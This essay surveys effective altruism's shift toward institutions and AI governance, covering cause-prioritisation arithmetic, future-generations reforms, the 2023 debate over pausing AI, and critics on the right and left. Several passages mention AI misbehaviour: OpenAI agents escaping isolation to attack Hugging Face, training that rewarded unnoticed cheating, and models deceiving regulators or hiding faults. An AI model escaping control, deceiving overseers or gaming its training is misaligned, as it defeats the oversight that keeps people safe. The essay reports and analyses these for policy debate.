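Gabriel and McElwee (2019) argue that effective altruists don't work on institutions when they address global poverty. For example, one project might be certain to save 100 lives, another might have a 10 percent chance of saving 5,000, and a third might have a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion. On average, these would save 100, 500 and 8,000 lives. Gabriel and McElwee think effective altruists fund projects like the first and third but overlook those like the second, which include much political reform. They suspect the reason is a preference for staying politically neutral. A preference for certainty can't explain the pattern, since effective altruists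 also fund work to prevent extinction, which is the least certain of all.

Some effective altruists accept part of this. The forum page *Systemic change* quotes a 2019 collection of essays on effective altruism, which calls it "perfectly plausible" that the movement neglects some systemic interventions. The page also warns against assuming that every systemic change has to be political.

A socialist critic argues in *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection* that effective altruists undervalue social analysis as evidence because it is speculative, and so risk supporting projects that prop up the system causing the harm. In the forum discussion of the article, someone also complained that effective altruists ignore the academic study of social movements. One reader replied that they had never heard of the field and asked for some good papers. That reply gives the complaint some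 support, but critics who want donors to change course do have to show them the evidence.

The philosopher Alexander Dietz argues that the principles themselves are at fault. He imagines two people who are each trying to do the most good and must choose A or B. Together they do 2 units of good if both choose A, 1 unit if both choose B, and none if they choose differently. If each expects the other to choose B, each does the most good by choosing B, so they can end up doing 1 unit of good when they could have done 2. Dietz concludes that effective altruists need to recognise collective obligations, for example to fund a political campaign together.

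In this game, A is the better choice for anyone who thinks the other person is more than one-third likely to choose it. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, doubts that effective altruists would fail to choose A, because they can talk to one another and agree on it. Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, adds that Dietz's argument isn't what the other critics had in mind. Broi thinks critics would do better to examine the methods the movement uses to choose its causes.

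### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists commonly compare causes on three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and effort already go into it. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. 80,000 Hours defines them so that they multiply to give the good done by an extra dollar:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

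80,000 Hours has scored causes on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Because causes differ so widely, it used a scale where two more points mean roughly ten times as much, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the three factors.

One member of the Effective Altruism Forum used this method to argue that the movement should do more for international cooperation on AI and engineered pandemics, partly because both looked like weakest-link problems.

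| Factor | Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Cooperation could cut existential risk by 0.5 to 1 percentage points | 14 |
| Neglectedness | Organisations spend about $114 million a year on related work | 6 |
| Tractability | Cooperation has a moderate record when its benefits are uncertain | 4 |

The importance score starts from Ord's estimates of existential risk, about 10 percent from AI and 3.3 percent from engineered pandemics. The writer thought better cooperation could probably prevent at least 1 in 20 of these catastrophes, which would lower the combined risk by 0.67 percentage points. To score neglectedness, the writer took the combined budgets of eight organisations, $57 million, and doubled the figure to allow for useful work in other fields. The writer had no formal training in economics or international relations, and was about 60 percent confident that cooperation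 alone could eliminate a significant share of these catastrophes.

A tractability score of 4 means that doubling the effort would solve about 1 percent of the problem. Here, that would cut existential risk by 0.005 to 0.01 percentage points, saving 400,000 to 800,000 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. If the effort had to stay doubled for ten years, it would cost $1.14 billion.

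| Tractability score | Share of the problem solved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | $14,000 to $29,000 |
| 4 | 1% | $1,400 to $2,900 |
| 6 | 10% | $140 to $290 |

MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets at $3,400. International cooperation is slightly better than nets if its tractability score is 4, far better if it is 6 and far worse if it is 2. If the writer's 40 percent doubt means a 40 percent chance that cooperation would achieve nothing, the middle range rises to between $2,400 and $4,800 per life saved, which makes the choice close. Counting future generations would favour cooperation but would not make the guess about tractability more reliable.

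The forum post contains little evidence that the right score is 4 rather than 2. Its two success stories are the eradication of smallpox, which by one estimate returned $159 for every dollar spent, and the protection of the ozone layer, which returned $11. The benefits in both cases were fairly clear, and every country shared in them. The writer admits that such successes have little in common with AI, where a government may hope to gain an advantage by refusing to cooperate.

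The writer worried most about the objection that governments might cooperate without prompting. The US-China dialogue has not produced inspections or limits on training, so advocates still have plenty to do.

Broi's criticism applies to the neglectedness score. Effective altruists usually assume diminishing returns, meaning that the first donors to a cause take the easiest opportunities and later ones achieve less. Political campaigns can have increasing returns instead. If a bill needs 60 votes in the US Senate, raising its support from 30 to 50 changes no law, but ten more votes would pass it. A crowded campaign that is close to winning may therefore be a better use of money than a neglected one that has hardly started.

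But campaigners often don't know how close they are to the threshold for success. Dietz's example was Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, and Broi replies that a donor could only have estimated how much a gift would raise her chance of winning. That chance might have risen roughly in proportion to the money, or more slowly because the campaign already had so much. The assumption of diminishing returns is therefore most misleading when campaigners can see the threshold, as they can in a legislature just before a vote.

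### Representing future generations

Some effective altruists wanted to change how governments make decisions in general. MacAskill and Tyler John, another philosopher, made the best-known proposals in a chapter of a book for donors that John co-edited. Cargill and John (2021), in *The Long View*, summarise the diagnosis: governments neglect the distant future because of uncertainty, bias, elections, and time inconsistency, the habit of abandoning a long-term plan when its costs fall due. MacAskill and John propose four remedies:

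- research institutions and archivists within government;
- posterity impact assessments, which estimate how a policy would affect future generations;
- futures assemblies, in which citizens speak for people who are not yet born;
- a house of the legislature for future generations.

Research and impact assessments only inform the people in power, whereas a legislative house for future generations might be able to block their actions. The more power such a house has, the more it matters that nobody can hold it to account on behalf of the people it represents. Someone born in 2200 cannot vote out a member who misjudged her interests, so members could easily end up promoting their own opinions about the future.

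The case for these reforms is also weaker for existential risk than it first appears. If Shulman and Thornley are right that the benefits of the best precautions to people alive today already exceed their costs, a government that served its current voters well would fund them anyway. Representatives of future people would matter more for projects such as refuges, though they could still help with other precautions by making officials pay attention to disasters that voters rarely think about.

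Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, looks at such reforms on behalf of donors in its *Longtermist institutional reform report*. It sorts the causes of political short-termism into what officials don't know, what they don't care about and what their institutions stop them from doing. It wants governments to get better at every stage of dealing with a catastrophe, from foreseeing it to recovering afterwards.

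To show that an institution can last long enough to matter, Founders Pledge cites Iceland's parliament, which dates from 930, and a Japanese temple-building company that its founder's descendants ran for more than 1,400 years. But these are exceptions, and most institutions of their age no longer exist. Founders Pledge also admits that the value of broad political reform is very hard to establish. Good plans and assessments do not seem to guarantee good decisions either. Founders Pledge notes that Britain was considered one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic before COVID-19, but then did less well than people had hoped.

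Small efforts can at least get politicians' attention. In another chapter of *The Long View*, Sam Hilton describes the early work of a group of British parliamentarians concerned with future generations, which he helped run. With the equivalent of one full-time employee for a year, the group recruited 75 parliamentarians, pressed for a select committee on risk, and supported a bill on the well-being of future generations. But Hilton was describing his own group, and the bill was still only a proposal. It is much harder to say whether any of this work made a catastrophe less likely.

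### From technical research to AI governance

Early work on AI risk had little to do with government. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to MIRI, which began in 2000 under another name and at first wanted to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. In 2005 it turned to the dangers. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, saw safety mainly as a technical problem of giving powerful machines human values. In 2025, MIRI published a draft treaty to stop superintelligence.

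Both organisations were older than effective altruism, but the movement adopted many of their concerns during the 2010s. Its members then had a practical reason to work on governance, because a technical solution protects people only if it is ready in time and developers use it. Someone who doubts either condition will want rules as well as technical research.

The first institutions these groups influenced were companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's largest donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, and its director took a seat on OpenAI's board. Campos and Schiff describe the resulting tension, in which the same people were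 trying to make AI safe and helping the companies that were making it more powerful.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington meant to inform governments. The grant was nearly twice the size of its grant to OpenAI.

By then, private donors were giving substantial sums to governance work, though not all of them were effective altruists. Judging by Harris and Deb's figures, private US foundations spent about $17 million a year on it between 2018 and 2023. The sums soon grew. According to Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, a single workshop drew people who planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024.

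Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in a 2020 essay that researchers doing such work can rarely predict which question a president or chief executive will face, so they seldom produce the exact answer in advance. They can instead build up what he calls assets, such as knowledge, trusted experts and a shared understanding of the risks, which people can draw on when an important decision comes up. A researcher who spends years studying how to verify arms treaties may therefore be useful in a negotiation that nobody had planned.

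Dafoe's account fits how policy advice often works, but it makes failure hard to recognise. A research group that has not influenced any decision can say it is preparing for a later one. Campos and Schiff see a similar difficulty across the field, because some of the dangers lie in the future and donors get little feedback on whether their strategy is working. A fairer test is whether officials used the group's ideas or hired its people when governments did make decisions.

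Careers advice changed along with the funding. By 2015, 80,000 Hours had stopped recommending the parts of banking that MacAskill thought directly harmful, and it favoured trading at hedge funds, management consulting and technology start-ups. Its online quiz recommended consulting to Srinivasan, and suggested politics only after she said she was bad at maths. 80,000 Hours later gave priority to careers as China specialists and to work on coordination between China and the West. In 2025 it made the risks of advanced AI its main focus, and Wiblin's advice on how to get AI measures through the new Congress dates from this later period.

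Effective altruists' move into institutional work follows from their reasoning about what would happen without a given person's contribution. A banker's donation can pay for a policy paper but can't ensure that officials read it. If few people in a ministry understand AI, adding one more may make a larger difference than another donor would.

Campos and Schiff describe the field as led by an elite, unlike the movements for animal welfare and against climate change, which presented their causes early on as social problems. An elite-led field can place well-informed advisers in the right offices, but it is less useful when a law needs votes, because advisers cannot threaten a senator's re-election.

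### Whether to reform government in general

In 2022 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the movement distrusts institutions and tries to solve problems from outside them. The critic thought capable democratic governments were the only way to handle nearly every danger humanity faces this century, and concluded that effective altruists should abandon AI safety research and help reform governments from within.

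The critic's most concrete evidence is a comparison of two vaccines. After a new strain of influenza appeared in April 1957, American companies distributed 40 million doses of vaccine by that autumn. In 2020, Moderna delivered its first doses for testing in February, but US regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. The comparison is unfair to the regulators, because manufacturers in 1957 already knew how to make influenza vaccines, whereas nobody had yet brought a coronavirus vaccine for humans to market. Even so, a government that could safely shorten a ten-month wait during a pandemic would save many lives.

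Effective altruists have paid for policy research in Washington, supported a parliamentary group in London and campaigned to change American criminal justice, which does not fit the charge that they distrust institutions. The Effective Institutions Project, which Founders Pledge recommends to donors, tries to influence governments and technology companies directly, and has commissioned work on how bodies such as the US National Security Council could respond better to AI.

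The critic's objection to working from outside government is stronger. Much of this money pays for think tanks and advice, which an incompetent or distracted government can ignore. 80,000 Hours partly answers this objection by encouraging people to take jobs in government.

Dropping AI safety research would be a mistake even for someone who cares only about institutions. The critic argues that lawsuits and insurance costs already make companies careful about ordinary AI, and that only physical limits backed by law could contain a superintelligent system. But liability can't make a company pay more than it has, and people have to know how to build and test physical limits. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they got out. A reformed regulator would still need researchers to tell it which safeguards work.

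Effective altruists usually reply that general reform is slow and crowded. Founders Pledge thinks there is a reasonable chance that AI able to transform society will arrive within ten years, and rebuilding a civil service or changing an electoral system could easily take longer. As for crowding, Americans spent about $14 billion on the 2020 federal elections, more than 100 times the forum writer's figure of $114 million for cooperation on AI and pandemics. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a difference that large lowers the neglectedness score by about four points.

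But most of that $14 billion went to deciding who would govern, and very little to making government work better. A reform that neither party cares about, such as faster hiring of technical staff, may be neglected even in Washington. The 2022 critic admitted not knowing how to reform institutions and asked effective altruists to work it out. Some effective altruists would like general institutional reform to rank alongside global health and biosecurity, with AI still first.

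Narrow reforms are the easiest to defend because they avoid much of the delay and can serve both aims. An agency that can hire specialists quickly and test an AI model competently would be useful even if the rest of the government didn't improve. Effective altruists who want such an agency may still disagree about whether it should have the power to stop AI development.

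## Effective altruists' dispute over slowing AI, and their critics

Until late 2022, people who feared extinction from AI seldom proposed slowing it down. Katja Grace, first author of the AI Impacts survey of researchers, thought this was a mistake. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she complained that some of them had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, yet considered it hopeless to persuade others not to build a dangerous one.

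Grace used "slowing down" to mean reducing the overall rate of progress, moving effort from dangerous work to safer work, or halting a kind of work until there was good reason to think it safe. She had no strong view on whether any of this was worth doing, but she complained that people had dismissed the whole range of options without much thought.

### Grace's answers to the objections

Grace argued that societies routinely hold back valuable technologies, in reply to many people who had told her that nobody can. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have avoided cloning humans without explicitly coordinating.

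The vaccine example also illustrates the harm delay can do. If a vaccine would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a thirty-year ban caused 1.5 million deaths. And some governments expect AI to give them a decisive advantage over their rivals, which neither a vaccine nor a cloned human does.

Others told her that a country which slows down will lose an arms race. Grace answered with a series of simple games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs a player 1 unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes 10 units from them. She then added a chance that everyone loses 10 units if anyone builds. If that chance is 50 percent, a player's expected payoffs are:

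| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The player builds | −6 | −1 |
| The player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. With these payoffs, the game is an ordinary arms race if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and neither player should build if it is above 90 percent.

The game's lower threshold of 45 percent assumes that extinction is no worse than losing the race, and Grace said she had made up the numbers. Most estimates of the risk from AI are far below that threshold, which seems to favour racing. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing, however, the threshold falls to about 8 percent, slightly below the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey. The upper threshold stays at 90 percent, so a player who is sure that the rival will build should still build. The game therefore gives much stronger support to an agreement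 that each side can verify than to stopping alone.

Grace also built a model in which the rival is already racing and half of a player's safety work helps the rival too. Even when unsafe AI had only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the player did best by putting everything into safety and giving up the chance to win, because it is better for a rival to win with half the possible precautions than to have an even chance of winning with none. This result depends on rivals using one another's research, which her friends doubted.

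Effective altruists also worried about betraying friends at AI companies. Grace thought this worry was mistaken, because most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world and none of them has a right to endanger it. She added that people who discuss these questions tend to plan only for the United States. She argued that if China is all that keeps America from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries do so.

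### The 2023 pause debate

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause AI development for six months. That September, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing. The announcement, *Debate series*, listed participants from AI Impacts, MIRI, other research groups and a major AI company. They were all speaking for themselves, and West didn't expect them to agree.

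According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the participants in the dispute all thought AI was dangerous, but none of them would defend the six-month pause. He sorted the possible positions into five groups.

| Position | Proposal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop for six months | It is too short to achieve much, and careless rivals catch up |
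| Surgical pause | The leaders stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead allows | Nobody may know when that is |
| Regulatory pause | Companies wait until a regulator can examine new frontier models | A model might deceive the regulator or do harm during testing |
| Total stop | Governments ban frontier models | Training gets cheaper until a ban would have to cover ordinary computers |
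| No pause | Development continues | Safety research has to succeed in time |

The surgical pause appeals to people who want researchers to study the most advanced models that are still safe. If the careful developers are two years ahead, they can stop for almost two years and still finish first. An anonymous researcher at a major AI company favoured tying the pause to tests. For example, companies might have to stop once a model could reliably do most of the tasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help.

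David Manheim, a policy researcher, wanted an AI regulator like the one that approves medicines. Alexander thought such a regulator would probably be too strict, but that this was tolerable if the alternative was extinction. He claimed that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since it set up its nuclear regulator in 1975, because the regulator let nobody build a plant. In fact, dozens of reactors started up after 1975, and strict regulation did not prevent a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

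Nora Belrose, of the AI research group EleutherAI, opposed any pause. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, gave three main reasons:

- **Safety research would suffer.** Researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems and correcting their mistakes, but a pause would restrict them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had mostly produced theory, much of which she considered wrong.
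- **Capability could jump when the pause ended.** The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years. After a ten-year pause, developers could suddenly train models with 16 times as much for the same money. People would then have little time to find and correct faults.
- **Development would move to less careful people.** Researchers who cared least about safety would join companies in other countries, or work secretly on computers abroad. Governments outside the pause would spend more on AI in order to get ahead.

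A global pause would avoid the third problem, but Belrose thought governments would never agree to one and that it would be dangerous if they did. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, she put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if a global pause worked, and the existential risk from failures to align AI at only 1 to 2 percent.

Manheim accused Belrose of attacking a straw man, a temporary pause by a few countries. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and applying existing laws to AI while they negotiated an international system that would allow only models shown to be safe. He noted that countries had restricted nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning without creating a world dictatorship. Belrose answered that he couldn't assume the negotiations would succeed, and that a small group of countries might end up pausing alone, with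 all the harm she had predicted.

Manheim is more convincing about tyranny, since inspecting data centres takes far less power than governing the world. Belrose had a fair point about partial agreements. A plan for a global system should cover what its members will do if China or the United States refuses to join.

Matthew Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, feared that a pause might never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he observed that governments and scientists had lifted some moratoriums quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA, while others had become lasting bans. Some participants wanted a lasting ban. Alexander feared one because he thought AI had about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world, but a century without it had a more than 50 percent chance of ending in ruin, most likely through engineered pathogens. He gave little evidence for the second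 figure. He still supported short, carefully designed pauses.

The dispute was also about tactics. Holly Elmore, who was organising protests against AI companies, wanted to take the case for a pause to the public, because polls showed most Americans already favoured one. The anonymous researcher thought public pressure would make companies do safety work that looked good instead of work that was useful.

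After the debate, Manheim concluded that the participants disagreed much more about what would happen than about what they valued. Belrose's numbers are consistent with this, since someone who shared all her values but put the risk from misaligned AI at 10 percent and the risk of tyranny under an inspection treaty at 1 percent could want a pause.

### What later events showed

No government had imposed a pause by December 2026, so most of Belrose's warnings remain untested. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week delay were too short to show whether capability would jump once a pause ended. Anthropic's delay is the closest anyone has come to a surgical pause, because the company held back while it was at or near the front of the field.

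Belrose has been right so far that the major powers would not agree to stop. Her claim that safety researchers need advanced models has some support from Amodei, who thought researchers would have learned little from a slowdown in 2023. His company sells such models, so he is not neutral.

Her optimism about alignment has held up less well. She argued that gradient descent would almost surely weaken any secret plan to kill people, because such a plan does not help a model win human approval. But gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's internal settings to improve its score during training, so it can't correct a fault that the score rewards. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating that nobody noticed. The attack weakens her reason for being confident that models won't form murderous plans, though it doesn't show that they do.

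Grace was largely right about persuasion. One of her critics, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, had expected a campaign for regulation to fail because voters and politicians like new technology. He had also expected it to make AI researchers treat safety advocates as enemies. By late 2026, 67 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, according to Wiblin. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed the July staff letter on pacing. Byrnes was right that strong laws would be hard to pass, but the main obstacle in Washington is the president's veto, not public enthusiasm for AI.

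Belrose had predicted that a pause would become a culture-war issue. Trump's officials later attacked effective altruism by name over a proposal merely to slow AI down. Voters are less divided. Wiblin reports that Democrats and Republicans feel about equally negative towards AI.

### From a ban to working inside the companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want to ban superintelligence. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their conclusion. In remarks that Belrose quotes, Soares compares building safe AI to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch, and Yudkowsky says that people have to succeed on the first attempt that really matters. If they are right, regulators cannot rely on testing finished models, because a test could itself be fatal. MIRI's draft treaty therefore restricts training and research.

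The argument is weaker if AI improves gradually, because researchers could then correct each generation of models and use it to help control the next. Yudkowsky and Soares don't speak for effective altruism. Their organization, MIRI, is older than the movement, and many effective altruists think disaster is far from certain.

In June 2025, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that most members, citing Carl Shulman as an example, would oppose a pause because they thought it would increase the overall risk, but would also oppose AI companies' racing and lobbying. Holly Elmore replied in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that Shulman had told her he objected only to unilateral pauses. She thought effective altruists resisted a pause because they saw themselves as a technocratic elite rather than grassroots organisers. Even if she is right about some of them, her explanation does not answer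 the worry that a badly designed pause would make things worse.

In a 2025 memo, MacAskill proposed that effective altruism broaden its work to help society through the whole transition to artificial general intelligence, including by preventing AI-assisted coups, preserving democracy, and considering the welfare of AI systems. He observed that AI safety had become a separate field with its own institutions and that some people saw effective altruism as a movement in decline. He suggested that about 15 percent of members should work mainly on such neglected causes, rising to 30 percent or more. He accepted that most of this work would seem unimportant to anyone who thought AI was very likely to seize control.

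MacAskill's priorities lead to a different view of governance from MIRI's, because anyone who shares his worry about coups will care who controls AI as well as how fast it arrives. A treaty that stopped superintelligence would address that worry only if the bodies enforcing it couldn't use AI to seize power themselves.

Many effective altruists work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The anonymous researcher in the 2023 debate thought the best alignment research happened inside such companies, and feared that public campaigns would disrupt it. Elmore objected that people who depend on a company for their salary may come to accept its view of the danger. She also argued that people confuse the public when they help build a technology they call deadly.

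Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety director who proposed deterrence between AI powers, makes a harsher accusation. His thesis in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) is that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce, so one who expected AIs to be much happier than people could in principle accept that trade. To show that this endangers anyone, Hendrycks would need evidence that such people make the important decisions and act on that belief. Many effective altruists joined these companies to prevent extinction.

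Wiblin, speaking for 80,000 Hours after the November elections, is now close to the supporters of a slowdown. He thinks that without extra time while models are near human level, companies will more likely than not build misaligned superintelligence that can hide its faults, and that this or some other mistake will lead to disaster. He advises drafting laws before the next serious incident because he expects that politicians' willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater.

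He expects lawmaking after such an incident to be very different from the present debate:

- The public may be so angry that politicians want to obstruct AI companies, whereas current laws try to interfere as little as possible.
- Many of the legislators involved will know little about AI.
- Politicians will have to explain their plan to voters in a simple message, probably "ban superintelligence".

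This supports part of each side's case in the 2023 argument over tactics. Elmore was right that a campaign needs a simple demand, and the anonymous researcher was right that such a demand omits important details. A demand to "ban superintelligence" does not specify which training runs to stop, who would inspect data centres or when the ban would end. Legislators in a hurry may adopt whatever text is ready, so people who prepare one gain a great deal of influence. They would have a stronger claim to that influence if they published their drafts for opponents to criticise before a crisis.

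### The campaign by Trump's officials

In mid-September 2026, the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology dangerous. Forlini and Nolan (2026) report these attacks in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. They suggest that the administration is attacking the movement to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to laws, because it fears that regulation would let China get ahead and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market.

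In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 70 percent leaned left, about 69 percent were male, 75 percent were white, and the average age was 32. These figures give critics good reason to doubt that the movement represents the public, but they are irrelevant to whether a company can control its AI agents.

The attacks do not seem to have made Americans less worried about AI. Forlini and Nolan cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and they think hostility to AI has grown since the campaign began. They can't show that the campaign caused this, because the public was also hearing about the Hugging Face attack and the AI companies' own warnings.

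Effective altruists are probably not the source of most concern about advanced AI, because their movement is small and its members still disagree about whether to slow AI down. In 2025, MacAskill argued that effective altruism would be controversial whatever it did, so its members should say what they thought was true instead of protecting its image.

### The charge that a network manufactured the call for a slowdown

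The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, went further in 2026, alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists in Silicon Valley to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It said they exploited the Hugging Face attack, the staff letter, and the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

Several of the connections it lists are matters of record:

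- Two non-profit organisations, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the staff letter. Encode's funders include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both linked to the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.
- Coefficient Giving is among the largest donors to Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR. So was the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.
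- Anthropic ranks first among the campaign contributors of one congressman who introduced an AI bill after the attack, and second among those of another.
- The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. His account was less than a week old.

Other links are much weaker, such as accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum and past personal relationships. One is through the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and so would be unlikely to join a conspiracy to slow it.

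The connections show that many people who work on AI safety know one another and depend on the same few donors. The timing of the interview shows that Coxon planned his publicity, as people with a story for the press often do. Neither shows that a donor directed the letter or that the signatories did not mean what they signed. The Stanford Review infers coordination mainly from the order of events, but events would probably have followed the same order if people who had worried about AI for years were responding to a dramatic incident. The paper ends by suggesting that the network may have a hidden motive, without saying what it is.

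The attack was real, regardless of who publicised it, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent evidence that its own systems were out of control.

Who funds the people making a claim matters more when outsiders can't check it. Nobody can test an estimate that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, so readers have to rely partly on the judgement of the person who gives it. If donors mostly support people who are already worried, the number of worried organisations is weaker evidence of the risk than it appears. Readers can examine an argument about incentives, or a log of what an AI agent did, for themselves, so they don't have to rely on trust in the same way.

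Research funded by these donors doesn't always reach alarming conclusions. The Stanford Review reports that Coefficient Giving provides most of the Forecasting Research Institute's funding. The institute's 2022 tournament produced the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent, one of the most reassuring figures in the debate. The suspicion that money influences conclusions also applies to opponents of a slowdown, because AI companies and their investors have far more money at stake than the charities do.

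### Whether long-term scenarios distort policy

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, criticises effective altruists for nearly the opposite reason. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that effective altruism and longtermism suit technology companies, because talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the harm their products do now. They make three philosophical objections.

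The critics first object to treating superintelligence as inevitable. They argue that if people assume it is coming, the only question left is how to make it safe, and citizens lose any say in whether to build it. This is a fair criticism of people who plan only for its arrival. But Grace made the same complaint about her own colleagues in 2022, and supporters of a ban reject inevitability entirely.

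Their second objection is that multiplying a guess about extinction by a vast number of future lives gives false precision. Loi and colleagues add that the method favours dangers with short, simple causes. They think a longer chain of causes is as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI: human rights violations might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They accept that they would need more research to show that longtermists systematically neglect such routes. In his memo, MacAskill moves closer to their position by asking effective altruists to work on preserving democracy.

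Finally, these critics say that the calculations look neutral but leave out rights and dignity, which are hard to count. They argue that as long as longtermists use this method, preventing extinction will always override present harms. That is true of the most extreme longtermist reasoning, but Shulman and Thornley's case for prevention mostly counts people alive today. Someone who cares only about rights also has a strong reason to object when a company risks everyone's life without their consent.

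The evidence of influence is mixed. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that in 2022 its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that effective altruists had access to policymakers, but not that the adviser changed any decision or that the senator would otherwise have done more about present harms.

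Their claim about whose interests these ideas serve looks weaker now than when they made it. They wrote in September 2025 that longtermism and effective altruism fitted well with the Trump administration's political activity, but a year later the administration was denouncing effective altruism as a threat to American dominance. A pause or ban would also cost AI companies far more than most rules about present harms.

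Loi and colleagues want governments to assess how AI systems affect fundamental rights, involve the people affected, and investigate problems such as election misinformation and discrimination by algorithms. Some of this would also help against larger dangers. An authority that can demand a company's records and punish it for hiding an incident is useful whether a model has discriminated against job applicants or broken out of a test. But the two programmes compete for money and legislators' time, and they differ most over development itself, because a rights assessment of a finished product would not stop a company from training a model that nobody could control.
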